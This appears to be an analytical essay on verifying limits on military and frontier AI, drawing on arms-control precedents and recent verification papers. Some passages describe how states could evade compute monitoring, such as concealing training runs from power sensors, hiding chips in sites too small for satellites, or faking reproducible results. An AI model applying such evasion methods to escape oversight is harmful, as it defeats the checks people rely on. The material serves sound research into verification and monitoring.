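Space technology became harder to verify as it grew more capable. Early satellites did few things, and American analysts were confident that they could tell a scientific one from a weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to disable it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. Two later attempts at a ban also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration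 told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help might expose too much about American satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control military AI face insurmountable obstacles, but AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. They left out components and enabling technologies, such as semiconductors and electricity, partly because rivals had little reason to ban them, so the absence of a treaty would have shown little. Their forecast for AI is therefore an extrapolation, mainly from five episodes they coded themselves.

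Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to an agreement among nineteenth-century states not to industrialise, and the comparison is persuasive for AI as a whole. But those states did negotiate limits on submarines, aircraft and poison gas, which all depended on industrial technology, and some of the limits held for a time. A rule could likewise cover one type of AI weapon and rely on its recognisable features, although the weapon's software would be no easier to examine.

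### The Biological Weapons Convention

The nearest precedent for AI arms control is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspection system. Pharmaceutical equipment can also produce warfare agents, and research into defences against a disease looks much like research into spreading it. Most weapons programmes were small and part of larger defensive efforts, so inspectors would have had to enter laboratories to check compliance. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the drafters left verification out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspection.

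The United States agreed to the treaty anyway. It saw little military value in biological weapons, had already decided to end its own programme, and assumed the Soviet Union would have few reasons to cheat. Soviet leaders valued the weapons more highly and invested heavily in a secret programme that violated the treaty. Other governments had great difficulty detecting it.

Negotiators later tried to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, but failed in 2001 (Vaynman and Volpe say 2002). By then, equipment suitable for making biological weapons had spread almost everywhere, and biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections that might expose their research. Fujimoto and Benz also blame the large number of governments and private organisations with a stake in the outcome.

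Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such compliance problems. It is hard to say whether they are right. The convention gave other countries false assurance about the Soviet Union, but without it the Soviet programme would have been legal, and there is little reason to think it would have been smaller.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, provides for intrusive inspections, even though peaceful and military chemistry are also hard to tell apart and the chemical industry is enormous. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference largely to commercial secrecy. By the 1990s the relevant chemistry was mature and widely known, and governments already regulated the industry closely. Companies had few secrets left that would help a competitor, and governments persuaded them to let inspectors in. A technology can therefore be open to inspection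 even when it is widespread and its military and peaceful uses are hard to distinguish, provided that inspectors would see little of value to competitors. AI developers are in much the same position as the biotechnology companies were, because they compete on methods that they guard closely.

AI is a harder case than biology in one respect, because armed forces want it for many purposes at once, including surveillance, planning and targeting. They kept biological weapons in specialised units, and some governments gave them up because they saw almost no use for them. An inspector in a vaccine plant would learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector with access to a military AI system might learn how several different weapons find their targets. AI may be easier in another respect, because training the largest models takes a lot of conspicuous equipment, while a biological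 weapons programme can be small.

### Checking that a drone waits for permission

Suppose two rivals agree that armed drones may find and follow targets by themselves but may not fire until a person approves. An inspector visits an airbase to confirm that a drone works this way. Mittelsteadt (2021) considers a similar case in *AI Verification*. He notes that a drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, communications, targeting and weapon release. The inspector may not need to see all of them.

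Inspectors who open the drone can see which chips it contains and how they connect. If the weapon-release system has no processor suited to AI, and no link to a part that has one, then AI probably doesn't control it. This isn't conclusive, because ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly, and Mittelsteadt accepts that they may be enough for a small drone. AI chips elsewhere in the drone don't prove a violation, since the agreement allows AI for finding and following targets. The designers can't simply isolate the release system from everything else, because nobody is on board and the approval has to reach it through some connection.

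An inspector would want to read the code that decides which instructions the weapon's release system accepts. Conventional code could be short, and an expert could confirm that it requires a valid approval message before the weapon fires. If a neural network sat between the message and the trigger, the expert couldn't check it this way, because nobody could read the network as they would read conventional code.

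Even if the inspector found nothing wrong in the code, two problems would remain. The inspector would need some assurance that the drone runs the version on the screen. The code can also confirm only that an approval message arrived, not whether a person sent it. The message comes from a ground station or a command network, where a program could issue approvals as easily as an officer could. To rule that out, the inspector would also have to examine the command system, which the host has much stronger reasons to hide.

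Mission logs might help by recording when the drone identified a target, when approval arrived and which console sent it. If approvals regularly followed requests within a fraction of a second, a person was probably not making the decision. But the host supplies the logs and could alter them or leave some out. Genuine logs would also reveal where the drones flew and what they attacked. Even then, they may not show the basis for a decision. Fujimoto and Benz describe a hypothetical nuclear command system whose logs show every authentication in order, while the AI model bases its recommendation on something they don't record.

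A live test is the most direct check. The inspector sets up a target, withholds approval and watches whether the drone holds its fire. Repeating the test with the radio link cut would make sense, since that is when a commander would most want a drone to act alone. But few hosts would permit thousands of flights, and by the calculation above, a drone that held its fire in all of thirty flights could still have a failure rate of almost one in ten. The flights would also show a rival how the drone searches for targets and copes with jamming.

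An inspector who did all of this could reasonably report that this drone, with this software, needed approval during the visit, but would have to infer the rest, including how the other drones in the fleet behave and how this one will behave next week.

### Could designers make AI weapons easier to inspect?

Long-range rockets became easier to tell apart because engineers built missiles and space launchers differently. Mittelsteadt proposes deliberately making weapons easier to check by settling in advance which parts inspectors may see. The parts that an agreement regulates, such as the weapon-release system, go into a verification zone open to inspectors. Sensitive parts go into a quarantine zone, which inspectors may not enter and must assume contains AI. Every instruction from one zone to the other passes through a checkpoint, a fairly short and simple program. The checkpoint could accept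 target coordinates from a navigation system in the quarantine zone but block a command to fire.

This is probably the best of the proposals for a single weapon, because an inspection would reveal less but still prove as much about the trigger. The obstacles are mostly practical. Subsystems in current weapons depend heavily on one another, a checkpoint could slow the weapon down, and greater openness raises the risk of cyberattack. Mittelsteadt expects states to introduce such designs gradually, as they develop new weapons. He points out that treaties have required long efforts before, and that the United States was still destroying its chemical weapons more than twenty years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

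The zones also leave negotiators to decide what counts as human control. A weapon would pass the inspection even if AI chose the target and an officer approved whatever appeared on the screen, but many supporters of human control would not be satisfied.

#### Detecting changes after the visit

A single software update could change an entire fleet of weapons before the next inspection, so checking a weapon once isn't enough. Missiles were slow to produce, which gave a rival time to notice a violation and respond.

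One partial solution is for the inspector to keep a hash of the approved code. A hash function turns any file into a short string. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but even a slight change produces a completely different one, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its string. On a later visit, the inspector hashes the code again and checks whether the two strings match.

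A match is very strong evidence that the file has not changed, and the host reveals none of its code. But it doesn't show what the code does or that the drone runs this file. For that, the inspector has to trust the original inspection and the device that computes the hash. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because a harmless repair changes the hash as thoroughly as a forbidden modification does. Mittelsteadt considers giving inspectors scrambled code that runs normally but that people cannot read. But he cites an estimate from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that an attacker could undo the best scrambling then available with about a day's work.

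He also suggests attaching a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic radiation from running electronics. The sensor would raise an alarm if the pattern differed from the one recorded at the inspection. In DARPA-funded research, a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. The method would be harder to use on a drone in service, because worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming can all alter the emissions.

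False alarms could make such a system unworkable. If each of 1,000 drones had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every day (an invented figure), there would be about ten false alarms a day. Lamberth and Scharre also worry that a state that improved its software just before a conflict might trigger an alert, and that its rivals might conclude it was breaking the agreement.

Lamberth and Scharre mention building the regulated code into read-only memory or a specialised chip instead. To change the code, the owner would then have to replace a part in every weapon, which takes longer than sending out an update and is harder to hide. But the owner also could not fix that code quickly in wartime. Lamberth and Scharre hope that software may one day prove how a program behaves without revealing private information about it, but they consider inspection a weak option until states can deal with rapid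 updates.

A life-cycle approach would check a system at several stages instead of only when the weapon is finished. These could include data collection, training, testing, delivery to a military unit, and each later update. Inspectors could then compare records from different stages, much as INF inspectors compared declarations with what they found on site. The main drawback is that inspectors would need more access. Training data and test results may show which targets a weapon fails to recognise, and that information would be especially useful to an enemy.

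#### Regulating something other than the software

States could also regulate what outsiders can see instead of the software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments that feared swarms of small autonomous drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how intelligent each one is. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check.

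The ban would also require armies to give up small drones that a person steers, which many of them would be reluctant to do. Checking the ban would not be easy either. Vaynman and Volpe found that people can convert many civilian drones to military use with few changes, and a drone that delivers supplies after a disaster may also be able to deliver munitions.

Another option is to regulate behaviour. States could agree on how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, and any crew nearby could see whether a ship complied. Each navy could still write its own software and keep it secret. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend focusing on behaviour when a technology is too hard to inspect, but acknowledge that a state can respond only after the damage is done. That delay is tolerable when a ship passes too close, since its owner can correct the fault before the next encounter, but much less so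 for a weapon that could decide a war in its first hours. Such rules also cannot cover AI in nuclear command systems, because a rival cannot observe it.

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that AI researchers should take the lead in building the missing verification tools. They want rivals to agree on which components inspectors may examine, such as weights, code, training data and logs, and how to protect the private information in them. Several parties would then check the results, whereas current AI commitments focus on developers checking themselves. The proposal is more a research programme than a solution, and they say that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

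Their most concrete proposal is to monitor the compute that states devote to military AI, which they hope would spare civilian research. The proposal depends on their hypothesis that the amount of compute indicates danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this. Even if the hypothesis is right, inspectors would have to distinguish military from civilian computing, and the same chips can do both.

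## Can chips and data centres be monitored instead?

A trained model fits on a drive, but training a leading one is much harder to hide, because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings with enough electricity and cooling to support them. Inspectors could track the chips instead of searching for files. This is the strongest reply to pessimism about verifying AI, and it follows nuclear practice, in which inspectors track uranium and plutonium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material.

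### The size of a training run

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international control of AI. Four of them set limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

Take 10²⁶ operations as an example, and assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, and chips in large training runs rarely get close to their rated speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

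4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could finish this run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt each. The run would therefore need about 29 megawatts for 100 days, or about 70 gigawatt-hours in total.

The number of chips needed is proportional to the threshold. Over 100 days, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 290,000 of these chips, and a run of 10²⁴ would take 290. Newer chips are faster, so a developer using them would need fewer.

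### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre.

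Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a fuller search would still leave around a million chips, or about 5 per cent, unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than thirty runs like the one above.

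Inspectors could use satellites to look for undeclared data centres. The most useful sign is cooling equipment, because a building with 10,000 H100s needs far more of it than most buildings that size. A site with 1,000 chips can look like an ordinary commercial building. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that the smallest site satellites can reliably detect has roughly 10,000 H100s. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

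The 29,000-chip run is well above that limit, provided its owner isn't trying to hide it. If the owner is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Satellites alone therefore can't prove that nobody is training a model of this size. Reliable tracking of new chips would help, because inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

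### Six layers of verification

Finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Are the known data centres doing anything else? Are there large groups of undeclared chips? A cheat needs to defeat the checks on only one question, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest set of checks.

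Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, or layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. They focus on activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What inspectors observe | What it requires | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models that the chips ran | Chips that both sides trust, and possibly the replacement of millions already in use | Limited versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
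| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices that both sides have checked; the fullest coverage needs redesigned hardware | Research |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Sensors, and a secure computer cluster for repeating samples of declared work | Research, with some early tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees choose to report | Regular, protected contact between employees and inspectors | Could start soon |
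| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Access to employees and agreed limits on the questions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Information from agents, intercepted messages and cyber operations | No cooperation from the other side | Already in use for other purposes |

The first layer provides the clearest evidence, because the chip itself records what it did. One chip feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see in full. A government could use it to test a rival's model without obtaining the weights, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. But chip security has a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. If the features in existing chips proved unreliable, replacing four million H100s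 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps and sensors do not rely on the chip, and inspectors could add some of them to existing data centres. Each side would have to check that the other had not built spying equipment into the devices. Taps also show nothing useful if the traffic is encrypted and the inspectors lack the key. Work on taps is at an early stage, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic.

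#### Accounting for the chips' time

The sensor layer accounts for what the chips did. A data centre declares its jobs, and inspectors rerun random pieces of them on a secure cluster to see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the pieces were false and rerunning a false piece always exposed it, rerunning 60 would catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time. In practice, an operator might be able to fake results that look reproducible, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

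Inspectors then use power readings to estimate the chips' total work and compare it with the declarations. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 of the chips from the earlier example, which provide 5 million chip-days over 100 days. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent, the other 500,000 chip-days would be enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The site could therefore hide a run of 10²⁵ operations, but not one of 10²⁶. Six such sites working together could reach 10²⁶ using only their unexplained chip-days.

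Power readings may also show what kind of work the chips are doing. Training on many chips has a regular rhythm, because the chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips could detect this rhythm when an operator had declared that the chips were only running finished models. The study's best concealment method escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, the 29,000-chip run would need about 56,000 chips. This is encouraging for the use of sensors, but it covers only training in which the chips work in step.

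#### Relying on people

The other three layers depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. The published reports on the AI models GPT-4 and Gemini credited 287 and 1,254 contributors respectively. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, which makes them the most practical choice if governments reach an agreement quickly. They would work less well in a state that limits a secret project to a few loyal people and watches them closely. AI may also reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

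Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, a cheat would have a 1 in 64 chance of escaping all six. The real chance would probably be higher, because some layers share weaknesses. Taps and sensors cannot help at a site that inspectors don't know about, and a small, loyal workforce would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues accept that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

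### What could start now?

The simplest methods are the ones available soonest. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. They examine how inspectors could locate chips, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and check that safety tests use the right model.

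To locate chips, governments could declare their data centres and let inspectors count the hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought a registry could be ready in under a year, and joint monitoring of everything entering or leaving a data centre in under two years. American inspectors did similar work at the factory gate in Votkinsk. These measures are technically easy but require a lot of access.

Inspectors could eventually check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. Servers in known places would send the chip a signal and time the reply, since a fast reply can come only from nearby. Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take two to four years to develop, partly because each chip would have to protect a secret key that proves its identity. In November 2024 they thought secure chip-based methods in general were at least two years away. Those two years have passed, and Koopmanschap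 and Barten still describe the main technical solutions as proposed but not finalised.

Scher and Thiergart's most promising method for detecting large training runs is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, much more than chips exchange when they use a finished model to answer written questions. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

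*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, allows for restrictions of this kind. They would hinder some permitted work, such as running models that handle video, and a new training method might need less communication between chips. But they mostly use existing technology, a clear advantage over secure chips if governments want an agreement soon.

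Inspectors may be able to prove that the model they tested is the one a company uses. But safety tests are still immature, and this proof is of little value if the tests miss dangerous behaviour.

### Why a fixed threshold doesn't last

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only a twenty-seventh as many after three years:

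29,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 1,100 chips

These chips would draw a little over one megawatt. Estimates of the yearly gain range from roughly twofold, which would leave about 3,600 chips after three years, to roughly fivefold, which would leave about 230. Satellites could not reliably find a site of any of these sizes. At a threefold gain, the run would fall below the 10,000-chip limit after one year. Faster chips would shrink the site further.

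Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more companies and much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of these do not specialise in AI, but inspectors would have to confirm this.

Baker and colleagues therefore see monitoring as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments understand new dangers and prepare defences before the technology spreads. They don't expect it to keep a particular capability out of reach forever. The more modest aim is much easier to defend, because although today's capabilities will become cheap, a developer that wants to stay ahead will probably still need an enormous number of chips.

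States could gain more time by restricting chip production or the research that improves efficiency. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking limits on research, covering secret projects, declared organisations and declared chips. But limits on research would be harder to check than limits on large training runs, because useful research can consist of ideas and small experiments, which are easy to hide.

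#### Gains after training

A developer can improve a model after the main training run by training it further on a narrower set of examples. The developer can also spend more compute each time the model answers a question, so that it works through more steps or compares several attempts. Daley points out that this can add capabilities without any new training run.

The draft treaty addresses this with a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training. Under the assumptions above, a developer could reach that limit with 29 chips in 100 days. The draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Monitoring on that scale would cover many universities and small companies, and would lose most of the advantage of watching only a few huge sites.

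#### Small models and finished models

Many military models would fall below any practical threshold. A training run of 10²¹ operations, for example, is a hundred-thousandth the size of the one above and would take a single chip 29 days. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. A network that recognises vehicles from a drone needs to do much less than a model that can write software and discuss medicine. Monitoring large data centres would reveal little about how many such drones a country has or how they choose targets.

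Monitoring chips and data centres also can't recall a model once someone has copied its weights, because closing the data centre leaves the copies untouched. Inspectors therefore have to detect a forbidden run before it finishes. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides updated their missile data every six months, which worked because missiles were slow to build. A 100-day training run could start and finish between two updates. Daley argues that AI monitoring would have to be continuous, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

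### Daley's feedback loop

Daley tests compute monitoring on a deliberately demanding hypothetical case, in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a certain size and ban undeclared runs above it. Both can keep developing AI. Laboratories and cloud companies keep records that are hard to alter, and a jointly run technical office compares them with chip inventories. If the office finds a discrepancy, it can request access. Each government gets some warning of what the other is about to build.

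He thinks this bargain could appeal to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. Both must also expect that an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than they could gain by hiding a run.

Even governments willing to accept monitoring would have to worry about espionage. The transparency-security trade-off applies because the same data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A rival could use the monitoring data to estimate how often a laboratory starts large experiments, how reliable the country's chips are and how fast the government could put them to military use. It could also keep the data and study them years later with better software.

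These worries drive Daley's loop, in which the inspected government fears espionage and shares less data, so its rival grows more doubtful and demands more access. Using AI to learn more from the available data doesn't break the loop, because the same analysis may expose more secrets, which leads the inspected government to restrict access further.

The argument is plausible but untested on AI, because no such agreement exists. The loop may also be weaker for some kinds of information. Epoch AI traced more than three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, so declaring who owns the chips might reveal little that is new. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Disclosing what the chips are doing is much more sensitive and would be most likely to start Daley's loop.

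He calls his main remedy filterability. Inspectors should receive the answer to the compliance question separately from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what they collected, kept and passed on. Before the agreement begins, experts would test how much a rival could learn from repeated answers or from combining answers with other information.

If each of 30 data centres sent inspectors one pass-or-fail answer a day, the answers would total about 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes, in a year. That is far too little data for anyone to steal a 140-gigabyte model. But in Daley's case the governments also announce their large training runs, and no filter can hide the timing of a run from a country entitled to be told about it. Filterability is therefore better at protecting the contents of a model than at hiding the pace of a national AI programme. Daley cites research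 that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he accepts that nobody has shown the idea would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

Daley also wants the two sides to jointly test possible ways of cheating before they settle their negotiating positions. They would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, have independent experts repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty while keeping dangerous details private. Seismologists did similar work for two decades before governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable, so he recommends short rounds of testing that can begin unofficially. Politicians could still exaggerate doubts, but they would have to argue against published results.

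### Which agreements could it support?

Compute monitoring is best suited to an agreement to announce very large training runs. Even incomplete monitoring could be useful there, because a missed run would do less damage than under a ban, since neither side would have given up its own development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes verification as a way for the two countries to cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders.

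Monitoring could also support a rule that companies must test their most advanced models before releasing them widely. The easiest version would cover only models companies declare. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can skip some of the four questions when a country is proving a narrow claim, such as that it trained a particular model in a particular way. To check that claim, inspectors do not need to search the country for hidden chips.

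A temporary halt to large training runs is harder to verify. If a data centre switches its chips off, inspectors can confirm this with a power meter, but the owner loses every legitimate use of them. If the chips stay on, inspectors have to distinguish permitted work from training. Either way, they must also be confident that no large group of chips has gone undeclared. A permanent cap would need all of this and a threshold that kept falling. With current methods, two determined rivals would have little reason to rely on it.

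An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would also need help from other states that host large numbers of chips, because a company from either country could rent chips abroad or divide a training run between several countries. If inspectors found a forbidden run, they would have to work out whether the government had ordered it or a company had acted alone.

Compute monitoring is much less useful for most agreements on military AI. It cannot show whether a drone waits for human permission, whether an officer reads a recommendation before approving it, or whether AI has a role in launching nuclear weapons. These all depend on how armed forces use a model, and armed forces can use a small or already trained model without a large training run that inspectors could detect.

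## Do states accept only the limits that suit them?

Monitoring chips does not show how armed forces use AI, so many limits on military AI would have to hold with little or no inspection. Whether they could hold that way depends on why states accept limits. A common answer is that states accept only limits that already serve their interests. If that is true, an agreement might survive without inspectors but would change little.

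### Two versions of the claim

People who give this answer may mean that no state signs an agreement it expects to leave it worse off. That claim is almost true by definition. If a government scraps hundreds of missiles it has just paid for, a defender of the claim can reply that the government must have wanted its rival's concessions more than the missiles, or it would not have signed. If the signature is the only evidence of what the government wanted, no treaty could disprove the claim.

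Others mean that states accept only limits that make them give up little of what they wanted, and researchers can test that claim. Suppose a state plans to have 500 missiles in five years. A limit of 480 would cut its plan by 4 per cent, and a limit of 200 would cut it by 60 per cent. If rivals often accepted cuts as deep as 60 per cent and kept to them, this claim would be false. They might still have acted in their own interest, because each got a matching cut from the other.

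To run the test, a researcher has to establish what a government wanted before looking at what it signed. Budgets, procurement orders and internal memos from before the talks are good evidence. Public plans are less reliable, because governments sometimes threaten to build weapons to make a rival negotiate, as Perkovich explains in *No Losers*. Such inflated plans make the eventual cut look like a bigger sacrifice than it was. Opening offers can mislead too. The Reagan administration proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981 partly because it needed to look interested in arms control to get Congress to fund new weapons. Gorbachev's government surprised the administration by agreeing in 1987.

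The answer also depends on whose interests count. According to Perkovich, an American president usually needs the support of military leaders for a treaty and has to fund other weapons to get it. A treaty can therefore suit a president and the armed forces while saving the country no money.

### What people want from arms control

Even within one government, people may support the same treaty for different reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, traces three purposes of arms control to different beliefs about what causes war. People who blame arms industries and militaristic culture want disarmament, and will often accept a small treaty as a first step. Those who blame weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first want stability, so they seek permanent limits on those weapons but not on defensive ones. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, so they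 seek tighter limits on the dangerous country than on its peaceful rivals.

Maurer finds that governments have usually pursued several of these purposes at once. This helps explain how rivals can sign the same text without agreeing on its purpose. It also makes it easy, once a government has signed, to find some interest that signing served. In Maurer's view, the American supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences advanced disarmament, stability and advantage together. The strategist Colin Gray, in a 1982 essay collected in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), argued that the treaty served Soviet purposes because it ended an open competition in military high technology. Either interpretation would explain why the two governments signed, so we cannot tell which is right from the fact that they did.

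### Easy promises are easy to keep

By the early 1990s several scholars had found that states usually kept their international agreements, even when nobody enforced them. They concluded that most violations came from vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen change, and that discussion and practical help worked better than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) questioned that conclusion in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They imagine a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

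Governments choose which treaties to join, so a good record of compliance may only show that they avoid difficult ones. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

The deeper the agreed tariff cut, the more a country can gain by cheating, and the longer the retaliation needed to deter it. In one example, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent if they had no treaty. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

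American arms agreements fit this argument up to a point. The two SALT agreements stayed close to what the superpowers were already planning. The INF Treaty and START, which cut warheads by about 40 per cent, went much deeper and had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as exceptions, because the older Soviet plans used for comparison came from a political system that soon ceased to exist. That caution is fair, but if a change of government always disqualifies a deep treaty, very little could count against the theory.

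Their evidence on punishment is better outside arms control. Between 1954 and 1978, tankers dumped three to thirty times as much oil at sea as an international limit allowed. Later rules required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and almost all tankers complied. Missing ballast tanks are also much easier to detect than dumping on the open sea, so the case doesn't show how much of the compliance was due to punishment. But shipowners did accept a costly rule once breaking it cost them more.

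Downs and colleagues think states can accept limits that require substantial sacrifice, but usually need a credible way to punish violations. This is weaker than the claim that states accept only limits that require little sacrifice.

### Gray's paradox

Gray was more pessimistic. He thought that rivals hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on it, and that once their relations improve they no longer need it. *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne, 2020) quotes Gray's conclusion that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". The jacket of Gray's *House of Cards* credits that phrase to the columnist George Will.

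Recent writers apply the argument to China and Russia. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the United States needs no arms control agreements with Britain or France. He argues that America's rivals want to overturn the international order that Washington wants to stabilise, so the two sides have little to agree on. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that negotiations do not improve relations by themselves. She thinks hostile governments use treaties to hold back the American weapons they fear, and break the terms that become inconvenient. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that Gray co-founded, published all three writers, so the two later papers are not independent support for his argument.

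Gray's paradox can also become a tautology. When two rivals sign a treaty, a defender of the paradox can always say that their relations had already improved or that the treaty did not matter. Testing the paradox would require separate measures of how hostile the rivals were and how much the treaty constrained them. Even then, people would disagree about cases. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) cites the INF Treaty as one that rivals negotiated during a tense period, but a follower of Gray could attribute it to the thaw under Gorbachev.

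Enemies can also have more in common than the paradox implies. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought it almost trivial to say that the superpowers had common as well as conflicting interests, perhaps especially in military matters. Two governments can disagree about who should dominate a region and still both want to avoid an accidental war.

Dodge's own account includes evidence against the idea that states accept only limits that suit them. She says that the United States has followed its treaties to the letter and has held back weapons programmes that would violate only the "spirit" of an agreement, and that this has weakened its security. If she is right, at least one powerful state has repeatedly accepted restraint that did not suit it. A defender of the idea could reply that American officials believed the restraint was worthwhile, but that would make the idea a tautology again,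 because any limit a state accepts would count as one that suits it.

### When an agreement needs no inspection

Some limits really do need no inspection. In the earlier illustration, a state preferred to comply if the chance of detection was at least (T − R)/(T + K), where R was the value of mutual restraint, T the gain from undetected cheating and K the penalty for getting caught. If R is still 4 and K is 2, but T is only 3, the formula gives

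(3 − 4)/(3 + 2) = −0.2

A probability cannot be negative, so the required chance of detection is zero. Complying is worth 4 and cheating is worth 3, so a state would do better by complying even if it knew it would never be caught. The agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it as long as the other does, even without inspection. Since nobody has to open a base to inspectors, the transparency-security trade-off does not arise.

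Rules that prevent collisions at sea are a simple example. A captain who secretly ignores them gains little and may damage his own ship.

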